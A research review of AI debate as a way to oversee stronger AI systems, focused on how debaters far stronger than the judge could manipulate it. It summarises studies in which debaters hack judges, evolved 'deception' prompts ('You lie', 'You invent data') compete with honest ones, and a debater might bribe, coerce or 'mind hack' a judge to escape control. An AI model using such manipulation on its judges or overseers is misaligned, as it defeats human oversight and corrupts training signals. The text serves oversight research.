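# Manipulation of the judge in AI debate when the debaters are far stronger than the judge

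## What AI debate is and what it asks of the judge

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and picks the winner, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), mainly as a way to train AI systems. The judge's verdict serves as the debaters' reward, and if lying is harder than refuting a lie, the debaters should learn to tell the truth.

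### Supervising work that the supervisor cannot check

Companies train AI assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. The method depends on raters who can tell good work from bad. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warns that when raters cannot do this, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, which a reader who does not understand the science cannot grade. Scalable oversight is the problem of providing a good training signal in such cases.

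Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by considering progressively harder tasks. A person can demonstrate the easiest ones. A person cannot perform some harder tasks, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge them by watching. In still harder tasks, the work contains flaws too subtle for the person to find, so a second AI system has to point them out. But an alleged flaw may itself be bogus, so the first system needs a chance to reply and the second a chance to answer that reply, which turns the exchange into a debate.

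Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as choosing the agent who "said the most useful true thing". Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had considered none of this beforehand would have changed their mind twice. The exchange continues until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess correctly and that the other side sees no way to overturn. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument instead of listing every advantage of every destination, and the judge has to assess the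 final statement in that line correctly.

### One debate from start to finish

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates between language models about science-fiction short stories. In one transcript, the debaters argue over who a character called Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. In both possible answers, she is the friend and neighbour of a boy called Eddie and goes on a hike with him. In answer A, which is correct, the two look for uranium, find no trace of radioactivity and have lunch. In answer B, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

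The debaters can read the whole story. The judge, in this case a person, sees only the question, the two answers and the transcript. A software tool marks each quotation in the transcript as verified if it matches the story word for word. Researchers call this difference in access information asymmetry, and use it as a stand-in for a difference in ability. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

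The debate has three rounds. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, using at most 150 words each, and see each other's argument only when the round is over. Each also has a private scratchpad. The debater for A opens by quoting Eddie's remark that there must be uranium nearby and the lines in which the two give up the search and eat their sandwiches. The debater for B quotes Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive inside an atomic pile. In the second round, A replies that this explanation comes from a conversation at dinner, well after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking what a radioisotope is. B quotes more of the explanation and calls the hike an educational journey. In the last round, A repeats the order of events, and B answers that focusing on timing overlooks Teena's continuing education throughout the story.

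The judge concluded that the isotope lesson seemed to have happened at dinner and put 85% on A. The quotation tool could not have settled this, because it checks only that the quoted words occur in the story, so a genuine quotation from the wrong scene passes. The outcome depended on the judge noticing a narrow dispute about when a conversation took place and not being swayed when B tried to make it look petty.

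### How the verdict becomes reward

Khan and colleagues used such verdicts to measure the debaters, but verdicts can also be used to train them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model this way on mathematics problems. One debater, the solver, writes a solution. The other, the critic, is rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution is wrong. The judge, a smaller model, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's is the remaining share, so if the solver wins six of the eight votes, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The learning algorithm then adjusts the debaters to make responses that earned higher rewards more likely.

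Some scoring rules also reward debaters for the judge's confidence in their answer, so a debater can gain by making an already convinced judge more certain. Michael and colleagues, whose main experiments had human debaters, scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. Under their rule, the 85% verdict on Teena would give the debater arguing for A a score of −0.23 and the debater arguing for B a score of −2.74.

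In the mathematics experiment, a single model plays both roles under different instructions. This is self-play, the training or testing of a model against a copy of itself. It keeps the two sides about equal in strength, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent could not refute.

The judge usually doesn't learn during training. Correcting its verdicts would require knowing the right answers, and debate is meant to work without them. Irving and colleagues gave the same reason for keeping the judge fixed in their first experiment. They also expected human time to be scarce, so they proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most of the debates. A debater with a nominally human judge may therefore spend most of its training arguing before a model of one. After training, users can skip the debate and take the system's first answer to a question,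 which is still shaped by whatever the judge rewarded.

Training of this kind takes a lot of compute, so many experimenters use best-of-N instead, which takes less. They sample N arguments, have a judge model score them and keep the one with the highest score. Khan and colleagues used the best of 16 for the debates they showed to people. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues unopposed for one answer. Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with the consultant defending the wrong answer half of the time.

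Letting only the debaters read a text gives them more information than the judge but doesn't make them more capable. The broader term, capability gap, means the difference in ability between debaters and judge, either on the task or in persuasion. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tests in mathematics, logic and science where the judge sees everything the debaters see, and in many pairings the judge is a weaker model than the debaters.

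### Persuasiveness and accuracy are different quantities

Persuasiveness is how often a debater wins the judge's verdict, averaged over true and false positions. Khan and colleagues have two debaters argue a question, then swap answers and argue it again, so that neither benefits from drawing the easier side. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the right answer. Unlike persuasiveness, it can be computed only when the right answer is known.

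Take a debater that meets a weaker opponent on 100 questions, defending the right answer every time, and then meets it again on the same questions defending the wrong one. It wins 70 debates in each set, so its persuasiveness is 70%. The judge was right 70 times in the first set and 30 times in the second, which makes 100 out of 200. A coin would have done as well. Two other invented debaters have the same persuasiveness and quite different effects:

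| Wins with the true answer | Wins with the false answer | Persuasiveness | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 30% |

If *t* is the win rate when arguing for true answers and *f* the win rate when arguing for false ones, persuasiveness is (*t* + *f*)/2 and accuracy is 1/2 + (*t* − *f*)/2. Because persuasiveness depends on the sum of the two rates and accuracy on their difference, a persuasiveness of 70% is compatible with any accuracy from 20% to 80%.

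When a debater faces a copy of itself, the average win rate is always 50%, because every win for one copy is a loss for the other. Khan and colleagues therefore measured persuasiveness in matches between different debaters and accuracy in matches between copies. Optimisation targets only the win rate. Accuracy has risen with it in most experiments so far, but a higher win rate does not mathematically guarantee higher accuracy.

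### Persuasion and manipulation

The theoretical case for debate assumes a judge that nobody can sway. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fixed algorithm that can do only quick checks, and show that with perfect debaters it reaches the right verdict on questions far too hard for it to answer alone. In one of their examples, a debater, Alice, states how many primes there are up to some large number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until one number is left, which takes about twenty steps for a range of a million. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number for primality, so Alice cannot change the result by being persuasive.

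Unlike such a judge, people and language models respond to an argument's order, length and tone as well as its content. Manipulation here means influencing the judge in ways that do not depend on whether the claim is true, such as exploiting a bias, an emotion or a framing effect. Persuasion by evidence does depend on whether the claim is true. For example, the debater for A could cite the dinner scene because it was in the story.

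Sources disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats influence as manipulation when the target lacks full awareness or understanding of it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that subverts honesty and autonomy, whereas rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives scrutiny. Some tactics are easy to classify. *CogManip* (2026) lists 15 manipulative tactics, including faked authority and false urgency, which rushes the target into deciding before there is time to check. Framing is harder to classify, and sources treat it differently. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) counts emotional framing as manipulative because it can work through cues unrelated to an argument's merits, while *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) includes framings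 with information and arguments as ordinary means of persuasion.

Awareness is an awkward test of manipulation in debate, since the judge knows that both sides want to win, and it is unclear what awareness would mean for a model judge. It is easier to test whether a tactic's effect depends on the truth, by giving the tactic to the true side and to the false side and seeing whether it helps both. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) did this with debates about detective stories, rewriting one side's arguments to make them longer, fuller of jargon, fallacious or anchored on an early claim. Among 369 human judges, the verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whichever side that was. The researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one model judge, so the figure does not describe the effect of rhetoric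 in general.

The truth test has its own weakness, since clear prose also helps true and false claims alike, but few people would call it manipulation. B's last speech about Teena is also a borderline case. It could be a fair reading of what the question was about or an attempt to draw attention away from a lost point. In his talk, Michael treats the boundary between manipulating people and edifying them as an open research problem.

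### Weaknesses that judges share, and weaknesses of one judge

How common a weakness is among judges matters for training. Many judges favor long arguments. Liu and colleagues cite evidence of this bias in both people and language models, and Khan and colleagues found that a GPT-4-Turbo judge gave higher ratings to debaters with larger word allowances. Other weaknesses vary from judge to judge. When Khan and colleagues swapped the positions of the two answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed its verdicts more than any other judge they tested, while human judges in debates changed theirs very little.

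A judge-specific exploit is a tactic that works on one judge but not on another. Replacing the judge exposes such an exploit, but does little against a weakness that the new judge shares. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models against various frozen judges, without an opposing debater, and found that the depth of the deception varied considerably between judges. This is consistent with weaknesses that are at least partly specific to each judge, although some judges may simply have been better at the task.

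Either sort can produce systematic error, a mistake that the judge makes in the same direction every time. If a judge favours length, averaging eight of its votes removes only the random error and leaves that bias in place. Training can then end in judge hacking, where the reward rises because the debaters exploit the judge's errors while the verdicts become less accurate.

The first debate experiment shows how strong debaters find such errors. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, then used it as a fixed judge while an honest and a lying debater took turns revealing pixels. The judge was 59.4% accurate when shown random pixels and 88.9% accurate with debate. Its mistakes on random pixels were scattered across the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9. The researchers suspected this was because debaters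 could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not show a dark spot where an 8 would be bright. The liar could find these lies by searching for winning moves, without understanding why they worked.

Debate relies mainly on the opposing debater to protect the judge from manipulation. Irving and colleagues expected that if one debater tried to manipulate the judge, the other could win by pointing it out, and Michael says much the same in his talk. This assumes that the opponent can recognise the tactic and explain it, and that the judge can discount it once warned. Debaters far stronger than the judge might use tactics whose effect the judge cannot notice and would not believe if told about it. This leaves open whether making debaters more persuasive still helps the judge once they can manipulate it unnoticed.

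## Why more persuasive debaters have so far made judges more accurate

The early experiments gave little reason to think that debate helped judges. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue over QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, in debates of one or two turns. According to Kenton and colleagues' 2024 comparison of oversight methods, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found a benefit with skilled human debaters, but not when GPT-4 debated instead. Perhaps the models argued badly, in which case better debaters would help the judge. It was also possible that more skill would mostly help the side defending the false answer.

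### Building debaters of different strengths

To test how debaters' persuasiveness affects judges' accuracy, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of unequal skill for their hidden-story debates. They used four language models and two techniques that leave the model itself unchanged. In best-of-N, the debater generated several arguments and used the one that scored highest. GPT-4-Turbo scored each argument without seeing the story, alongside a placeholder in which the opponent merely claims to be right. In critique and refinement, a critic that could see the story wrote several criticisms of a draft, a model picked the most helpful one, and the debater used it to rewrite the argument. Best-of-N made debaters more persuasive than critique did, although the gains for GPT-4-Turbo debaters levelled off at about 16 samples. The choice of underlying model affected persuasiveness more than either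 technique did.

The researchers ran a tournament over 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and converted the debaters' win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A debater rated *d* points above its opponent should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their debates, which is about 76% for a lead of 200 points. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141, averaged over several model judges, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had −60, a difference of 201 points.

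Khan and colleagues also rated each debater separately on debates where it defended the correct answer and debates where it defended the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings.

The advantage determines how often the judge is right when a debater faces a copy of itself. Suppose a debater has a rating of 150 when it defends true answers and 50 when it defends false ones. The advantage is 100 points, so the judge is right 64% of the time. Now suppose that best-of-N raises the two ratings to 300 and 150. The copy defending the false answer has gained 100 points and would fool the judge more often against the old opponent. But its actual opponent has gained 150 points, so the advantage grows to 150 and the judge is right 70% of the time. If the ratings had instead risen to 250 and 200,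 their average would be the same, but the judge would be right only 57% of the time. Judges can therefore become more accurate while debaters get better at defending false answers, as long as the debaters improve more at defending true ones.

When each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, judge accuracy rose with the debater's overall rating. However, Kenton and colleagues suspect that the trend is flatter for the stronger debaters, and later researchers called its direction ambiguous for models at the level of GPT-4.

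With GPT-4-Turbo and best-of-16 on both sides, the judges' accuracy was as follows:

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (wider set of questions) |

The human figures for consultancy and debate come from 21 judges and 47 questions, and the human figure of 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions. The 89% comes from QuALITY, which reported it for readers of the full text. Khan and colleagues expected such readers to do better on their own questions, because they had kept only those that every unhurried reader answered correctly. For GPT-4-Turbo, debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge that knew nothing of the story and one that could read it. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds did not change the judges' accuracy.

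In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as best-of-N made consultants more persuasive, because those with the wrong answer gained more persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues suggest that models tuned on human feedback already argue well for true answers and badly for false ones, so selection has more room to improve the false arguments. Selection also gives the consultant a chance to explore deceptive approaches. The judge in these tests was easily persuaded, agreeing with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Even so, the contrast with debate matters for manipulation, because the same models, improved by the same technique, made the judge more accurate when they had an opponent.

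### What the stronger debaters did differently

More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate partly because of how they used quotations. Within each family of models, the more persuasive debaters used more verified quotations. They also preferred longer ones, whereas weaker debaters more often invented or repeated quotations. The most direct way to become more persuasive in this game was to show the judge more of the story, which usually contains more evidence for the true answer than for a false one.

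Human judges' mistakes suggest that the true side also had more unused evidence. The researchers read every debate in which people chose the wrong answer, 12% of the total. In 67% of these, the debater with the correct answer had made poor use of the evidence, often by failing to quote a line from the story that would have proved its case or refuted its opponent. In 26%, it had not responded adequately to the other side, and inattentive judging contributed to 25% (an error could have several causes). A more skilful debater could have found the missing lines. No such lines exist for a false answer, although a debater can still find passages that seem to support it out of context, as the debater in the uranium story did.

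This account explains why the correlation appeared, but also suggests that it need not last. Once the truthful debater has found the best quotations, it can become more persuasive only by other means.

### Whether the gains carried over to other judges

GPT-4-Turbo both selected the arguments and judged the debates, so the debaters might have been learning to suit GPT-4-Turbo in particular. Khan and colleagues checked this by having Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same tournament and debates between copies of the same model. The debaters' ratings shifted, and both judges were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo, but all three judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger. The arguments GPT-4-Turbo selected therefore also helped judges that hadn't selected them.

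The researchers also kept GPT-4-Turbo as judge but had another model, GPT-4-Base, pick the arguments. Accuracy was lower than when the judge's own model picked them, and rose less clearly with debater strength. The researchers attributed this to the two models having different preferences. If so, fitting the arguments to the judge's preferences made the judge more accurate, whereas judge hacking would make it less accurate. But GPT-4-Base strongly favours one answer position and may be bad at picking arguments. The comparison also reused the debaters' old ratings, although a different selector could have changed their strength.

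Human judges are a harder test because their preferences did not guide the selection. Khan and colleagues showed them debates by two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 (rated −60). Accuracy was clearly lower than with GPT-4-Turbo debaters, so the link between persuasiveness and accuracy held for people too, though this was a coarse comparison on different sets of questions. But the two weaker debaters gave nearly identical results, even though the model judges' ratings put them 139 points apart. Based on those ratings, the difference should have been more noticeable than the one between Claude and GPT-4-Turbo, which were 62 points apart. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models differ in what persuades them.

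### Smaller gains on a wider range of tasks

Debate suits reading questions with a hidden story unusually well, because the judge can learn the relevant facts only from the debaters. Khan and colleagues had already obtained poor results on other tasks. On ten standard benchmarks with nothing hidden from the judge, GPT-4 did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than when answering alone, except on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A weaker judge, Claude 2, gained nothing from watching GPT-4 debate general-knowledge questions.

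Kenton and colleagues tested this more systematically, on nine tasks with 128 questions from each. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and four models served as judges: the small Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. On the three tasks with a hidden article, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with debate than with consultancy or on its own. Gemma 7B did no better with debate than on its own. Every judge did best when it could read the article.

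On the five text tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate beat consultancy, but its advantage over unaided answering was small or absent. Debate helped GPT-3.5 as a judge (*p* = 0.037), made no statistically significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 (*p* = 0.1), and left Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate than they were without it. On the remaining task, which combined text and images, debate and unaided answering did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that beating consultancy is a modest achievement, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time.

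Kenton and colleagues then measured persuasiveness as Khan and colleagues had, but with five debaters that each made a single opening argument. All five were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer. On the hidden-article tasks, the stronger debaters gained slightly more from being right and made the judge somewhat more accurate. On tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters differed less in strength, the judge's accuracy barely varied between them, and the advantage of the correct answer did not clearly grow with skill. Choosing the best of four arguments raised Gemini Pro 1.5's persuasiveness rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for training, because best-of-N selection is meant to approximate it. Their selection was weaker than that of Khan and colleagues because it used four samples instead of 16, and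 the debaters' model chose among them instead of the judge's model.

Some of the judges' mistakes cast doubt on whether a good opponent is enough. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about formal logic in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly, and found that the judge had made its own logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in the false argument, but the judge didn't use it. More persuasive debaters can do little for such a judge unless they can also make the flaw plain enough for that judge to see.

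Debate looked better in a variant closer to real use, where a debater chooses which answer to defend. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-article questions and 84% of the other text questions. A consultant that also chose its own answer convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also rejected some right ones. Training a model on the debate verdicts would be less likely to reinforce its existing mistakes.

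### From selecting arguments to training debaters

None of these experiments trained debaters on the judge's verdicts, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They knew of one earlier attempt to train debaters for oversight, at Anthropic in 2023, which had not significantly increased judge accuracy. That project used reinforcement learning and, according to Khan and colleagues, single-turn debates without human judges. Kenton and colleagues, who mention that the judge was also trained, still call its results promising.

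Arnesen and colleagues tested debate on QuALITY questions about a story hidden from the judge, with verified quotations from the story. The debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, small for its time, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo. They first fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts because it was overconfident and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. They trained the debater to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, then had it learn from debates against itself.

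At each of the debater's turns, the researchers sampled two speeches and continued the debate to its end from each. A speech's reward was the judge's average final confidence in the debater's answer. Training then made the debater more likely to give the speech with the higher reward, in proportion to the difference between the two rewards. The method is a variant of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between pairs of responses. The researchers ran it twice, adding 7,512 pairs each time, and used the correct answers only afterwards, to measure accuracy on 433 new questions.

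The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% before self-play to 67% after. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (*p* < 10⁻⁶). The larger rise in win rate is not directly comparable, because a debater won a match if the judge's confidence in it, averaged over two debates with the sides swapped, was above 50%. A slight but consistent edge could therefore produce many wins.

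A consultant trained in the same way went from convincing the judge 36% of the time to about half of the time, but the judge became no more accurate. After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this drop was barely statistically significant. In the trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotes from its first.

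Arnesen and colleagues also checked whether the new skills worked on a different judge, GPT-4o, which they had not fine-tuned. Across versions of the debater, the win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For the consultants it was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what convinces one particular judge. Facing an opponent seems to have discouraged judge-specific exploits, at least at this level of training, perhaps because an empty assertion is easier to spot next to a speech full of evidence.

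It is less clear that the opponent's replies contributed to this. To isolate their effect, the researchers showed the judge speeches from two consultants side by side, one for each answer, written without knowledge of each other. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was 75% accurate in this format and 77% accurate in debate. It was 68% accurate with a single consultant, and 72% when the researchers averaged its separate verdicts on two opposed consultants. The judge was also as accurate in one-turn debates, where neither debater can reply, as in two-turn debates. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from the judge seeing evidence for both answers together. Refutation contributed little, although the theory of debate relies on it, as does the hope that one debater will expose another's manipulation.

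### Evolving strategies for persuasion and for truth

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) compared rewarding debaters for persuading the judge with rewarding them for right answers, which would seem safer when those answers are available during training. The debates, on QuALITY, were otherwise identical. The researchers evolved the instructions that told a debater how to argue and left the models unchanged. The models were from the Qwen 2.5 family and had 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters.

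The process began with 35 instructions in seven families: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and deliberately inept persuasion. In each generation, debaters following different instructions debated each other in a tournament. The process then removed the lower-rated half of each family, except in the inept family, a control, where it removed the higher-rated half. A language model wrote new variants of the remaining instructions. In the persuasion condition, an instruction's rating depended on winning the judge's verdict. In the truth condition, the researchers rated pairs of opposing instructions by how often the judge reached the right answer.

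After 20 generations, the researchers compared accuracy on the questions used during evolution with accuracy on new ones. Accuracy dropped less for strategies evolved for persuasion than for those evolved for truth in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. The researchers emphasise the largest difference, 13.94 percentage points, but it comes from the smallest model and only three questions, which a strategy can easily overfit. With 100 questions, persuasion had the smaller drop by 0.59 points for the smallest model and 3.18 for the largest, while truth had the smaller drop by 1.61 points for the middle one. These differences measure how well the strategies transferred to new questions, not how accurate the judge was, but persuasion also often matched or exceeded truth in accuracy on the new questions.

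In one run with the smallest model and ten questions, strategies' persuasion ratings correlated with judge accuracy on new questions at 0.892. This agrees with the earlier results, but the calculation covered all seven families, including the one the researchers had bred to be bad at persuading. Including very weak strategies can produce a strong correlation even if persuasiveness and accuracy have little relationship among the good ones.

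In an evolutionary run on 100 questions, the rationality family of prompts improved the most at first and led until the last two generations, when the deception family overtook it. The deception family had started from instructions such as "You invent data" and "You lie", and later versions had the debater present itself as the leading authority and claim a broad consensus. A change of lead at the end of one run is weak evidence of a trend, but it does show that deceptive strategies could compete with honest ones under an objective that, on average, was associated with higher accuracy. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone because it can encourage deception.

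### The conditions these results share

The positive results come mostly from debates with checkable quotations. Khan and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when they saw only the debaters' own arguments than when they also saw quotations, and most accurate when they saw only the quotations. The arguments therefore helped the false side on balance, but the quotations more than offset this. Khan and colleagues point out that without quotations, a debater could invent an alternative story that the judge could not disprove. The positive result from Reedi and colleagues is a partial exception, since their instructions to debaters and judges don't mention quote checking.

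Whenever the researchers measured the effect of skill on accuracy, each debater faced a copy of itself, so the two sides were equally strong and any trick available to the false side was also available to the true side. Most of the models had also gone through training that encourages honesty. Khan and colleagues found that models often concede when defending a wrong answer, which makes the judge's task easier. The researchers chose plausible wrong answers partly to prevent this.

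The debates were short, with one to three rounds and, in most cases, a limit of about 150 words per speech. Extending them did not make judges more accurate. When Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge held steady, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell markedly after the second. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three.

Finally, these studies put only light pressure on the debaters to persuade. Khan and colleagues picked from at most 32 arguments, Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model through two iterations, and Reedi and colleagues changed only the instructions. Heavier training has since had more mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also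 learned to hack the judge.

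## When persuasion helps the truth and when it helps the lie

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it holds, two equally strong debaters who have settled on their best strategies should both tell the truth as convincingly as they can, since a lie would give the opponent an easy win. If it fails for some kind of question, the same training rewards them for lying well.

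### Why lying should be harder

A liar has to make a false answer fit everything else the judge might learn, while the opponent needs to find only one place where it doesn't fit. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game for people. Both debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each debater may reveal a single pixel. Alice honestly says the animal is a cat, and Bob says it is a dog. Alice draws a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to explain those pixels too, and every explanation commits him to more claims about the picture, until the two disagree about one pixel and Alice reveals it. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie when they played the game, but they did not run a formal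 experiment.

The original rules also favour the honest side. Refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win, however many others the opponent has made. According to Michael and colleagues, the 2018 proposal also had the judge vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie, so if lies are easier to refute, the best debaters never lie. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule from their own experiments. Without it, a debater can be caught in a lie and still win the debate on other points.

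Debaters in the original game also choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood as a lawyer might have to. Most experiments with language models instead assign one debater the wrong answer, so they measure how well a lie does when a debater has to defend it, but not whether a debater would choose to lie.

### What could go wrong with a human judge

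The first of many worries in the 2018 paper is belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by what they already believe instead of by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. The mathematical results suggest that debate works when the judge's ability is above some threshold, but Irving and colleagues leave open whether people are above it.

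Irving and colleagues suggest training judges, giving more weight to the better ones or taking a majority vote, although a vote would not remove a prejudice that most judges share. The debaters would also adapt, and Irving and colleagues think the best strategies would probably include ways of influencing belief bias. This would help the judge if the bias is easier to weaken than to strengthen, and harm the judge otherwise.

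A judge without prejudices may still not understand the argument. In one thought experiment by Irving and colleagues, the debaters dispute a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1,729, Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until only one inference is in dispute. The judge may be able to check its logical form without knowing what the terms mean. But Irving and colleagues also ask whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but has a hidden flaw. They would accept a debate that ended in an honest admission of ignorance, but they warn that successful lies "could be disastrous".

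They also concede that training an AI system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. Nobody can define honesty in advance well enough to score it, so the obvious fix, rewarding both debaters when both are honest, could let them collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. Keeping them opposed avoids this, but it relies on each debater to expose the other.

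### Can the opponent undo the manipulation?

One reason to rely on the opponent is that it can win the debate by exposing a manipulative speech. In self-play, where both debaters are copies of the same model, each has some chance of recognising a tactic the other can use. Irving and colleagues also propose letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute".

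They apply the same reasoning to an extreme form of manipulation that they call a mind hack, in which a misaligned AI system talks a person into doing something dangerous. They doubt that one short sentence could do this, so if statements are short, the attempt would take several turns and the opponent could interrupt. There might also be an early sign, such as a debater that starts to win whenever it speaks first. But they acknowledge that this would not help if the first successful hack were enough to set the system free.

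A debater who recognises a tactic can warn the judge, but that is not enough if the judge does not use the warning, as happened in some of the formal-logic debates that Kenton and colleagues read. Manipulation may also be harder to explain than a logical error. A debater might know that a certain order of examples makes this judge more trusting, but be unable to explain why in a way the judge would believe.

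A judge may understand a warning about an emotional argument and still be swayed by it. Irving and colleagues imagine Bob making one emotionally convincing point and one weaker one. Alice shows that the weaker point was misleading, which should be enough under the rules, but the judge may be tempted to keep believing the emotional one. Suppose she also tells the judge that the emotional point, a story about a sick child, has no bearing on whether a drug works. The judge can agree with her and still be swayed by the story when choosing a winner. This is plausible, but experiments on human judges are needed to show how people respond in practice.

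Kovařík and Carey (2019) point out in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a mathematical study of debate, that debaters might try to bribe or coerce the judge. This can work even if the debater can't keep its promise or carry out its threat, as long as the judge believes it can. An opponent could reply that the threat is empty, but a judge who thinks it is probably empty may still give in if a wrong verdict seems much less harmful than what the debater threatens.

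A debater defending a falsehood can also warn the judge about manipulation, by accusing an honest opponent of playing on the judge's feelings or by describing accurate evidence as an attempt to overwhelm the judge with detail. The judge then has to decide which accusations are fair. Kovařík and Carey consider holding a second debate on whether a debater is arguing fairly, but caution that this question may sometimes be harder to judge than the original one.

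A debater may manipulate the judge without making a false statement. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a formal model that a debater who has to reach the correct verdict can still influence what else the judge comes to believe by choosing which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them.

The incentive to expose manipulation is also weaker than it first appears, because the opponent is rewarded only for winning. If responding to manipulation with more manipulation wins more often than exposing it, training will favour that response. Irving and colleagues also describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and lose the skill of pointing out lies because they no longer need it, which then lets a debater that starts lying again win easily.

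### A small model of evidence and prejudice

How much damage manipulation does depends on how strong it is compared with the evidence, and on whether it favours the lie or merely adds noise. The following formula is the author's illustration, with invented numbers:

P(judge right) = Φ((*e* − *b*)/σ)

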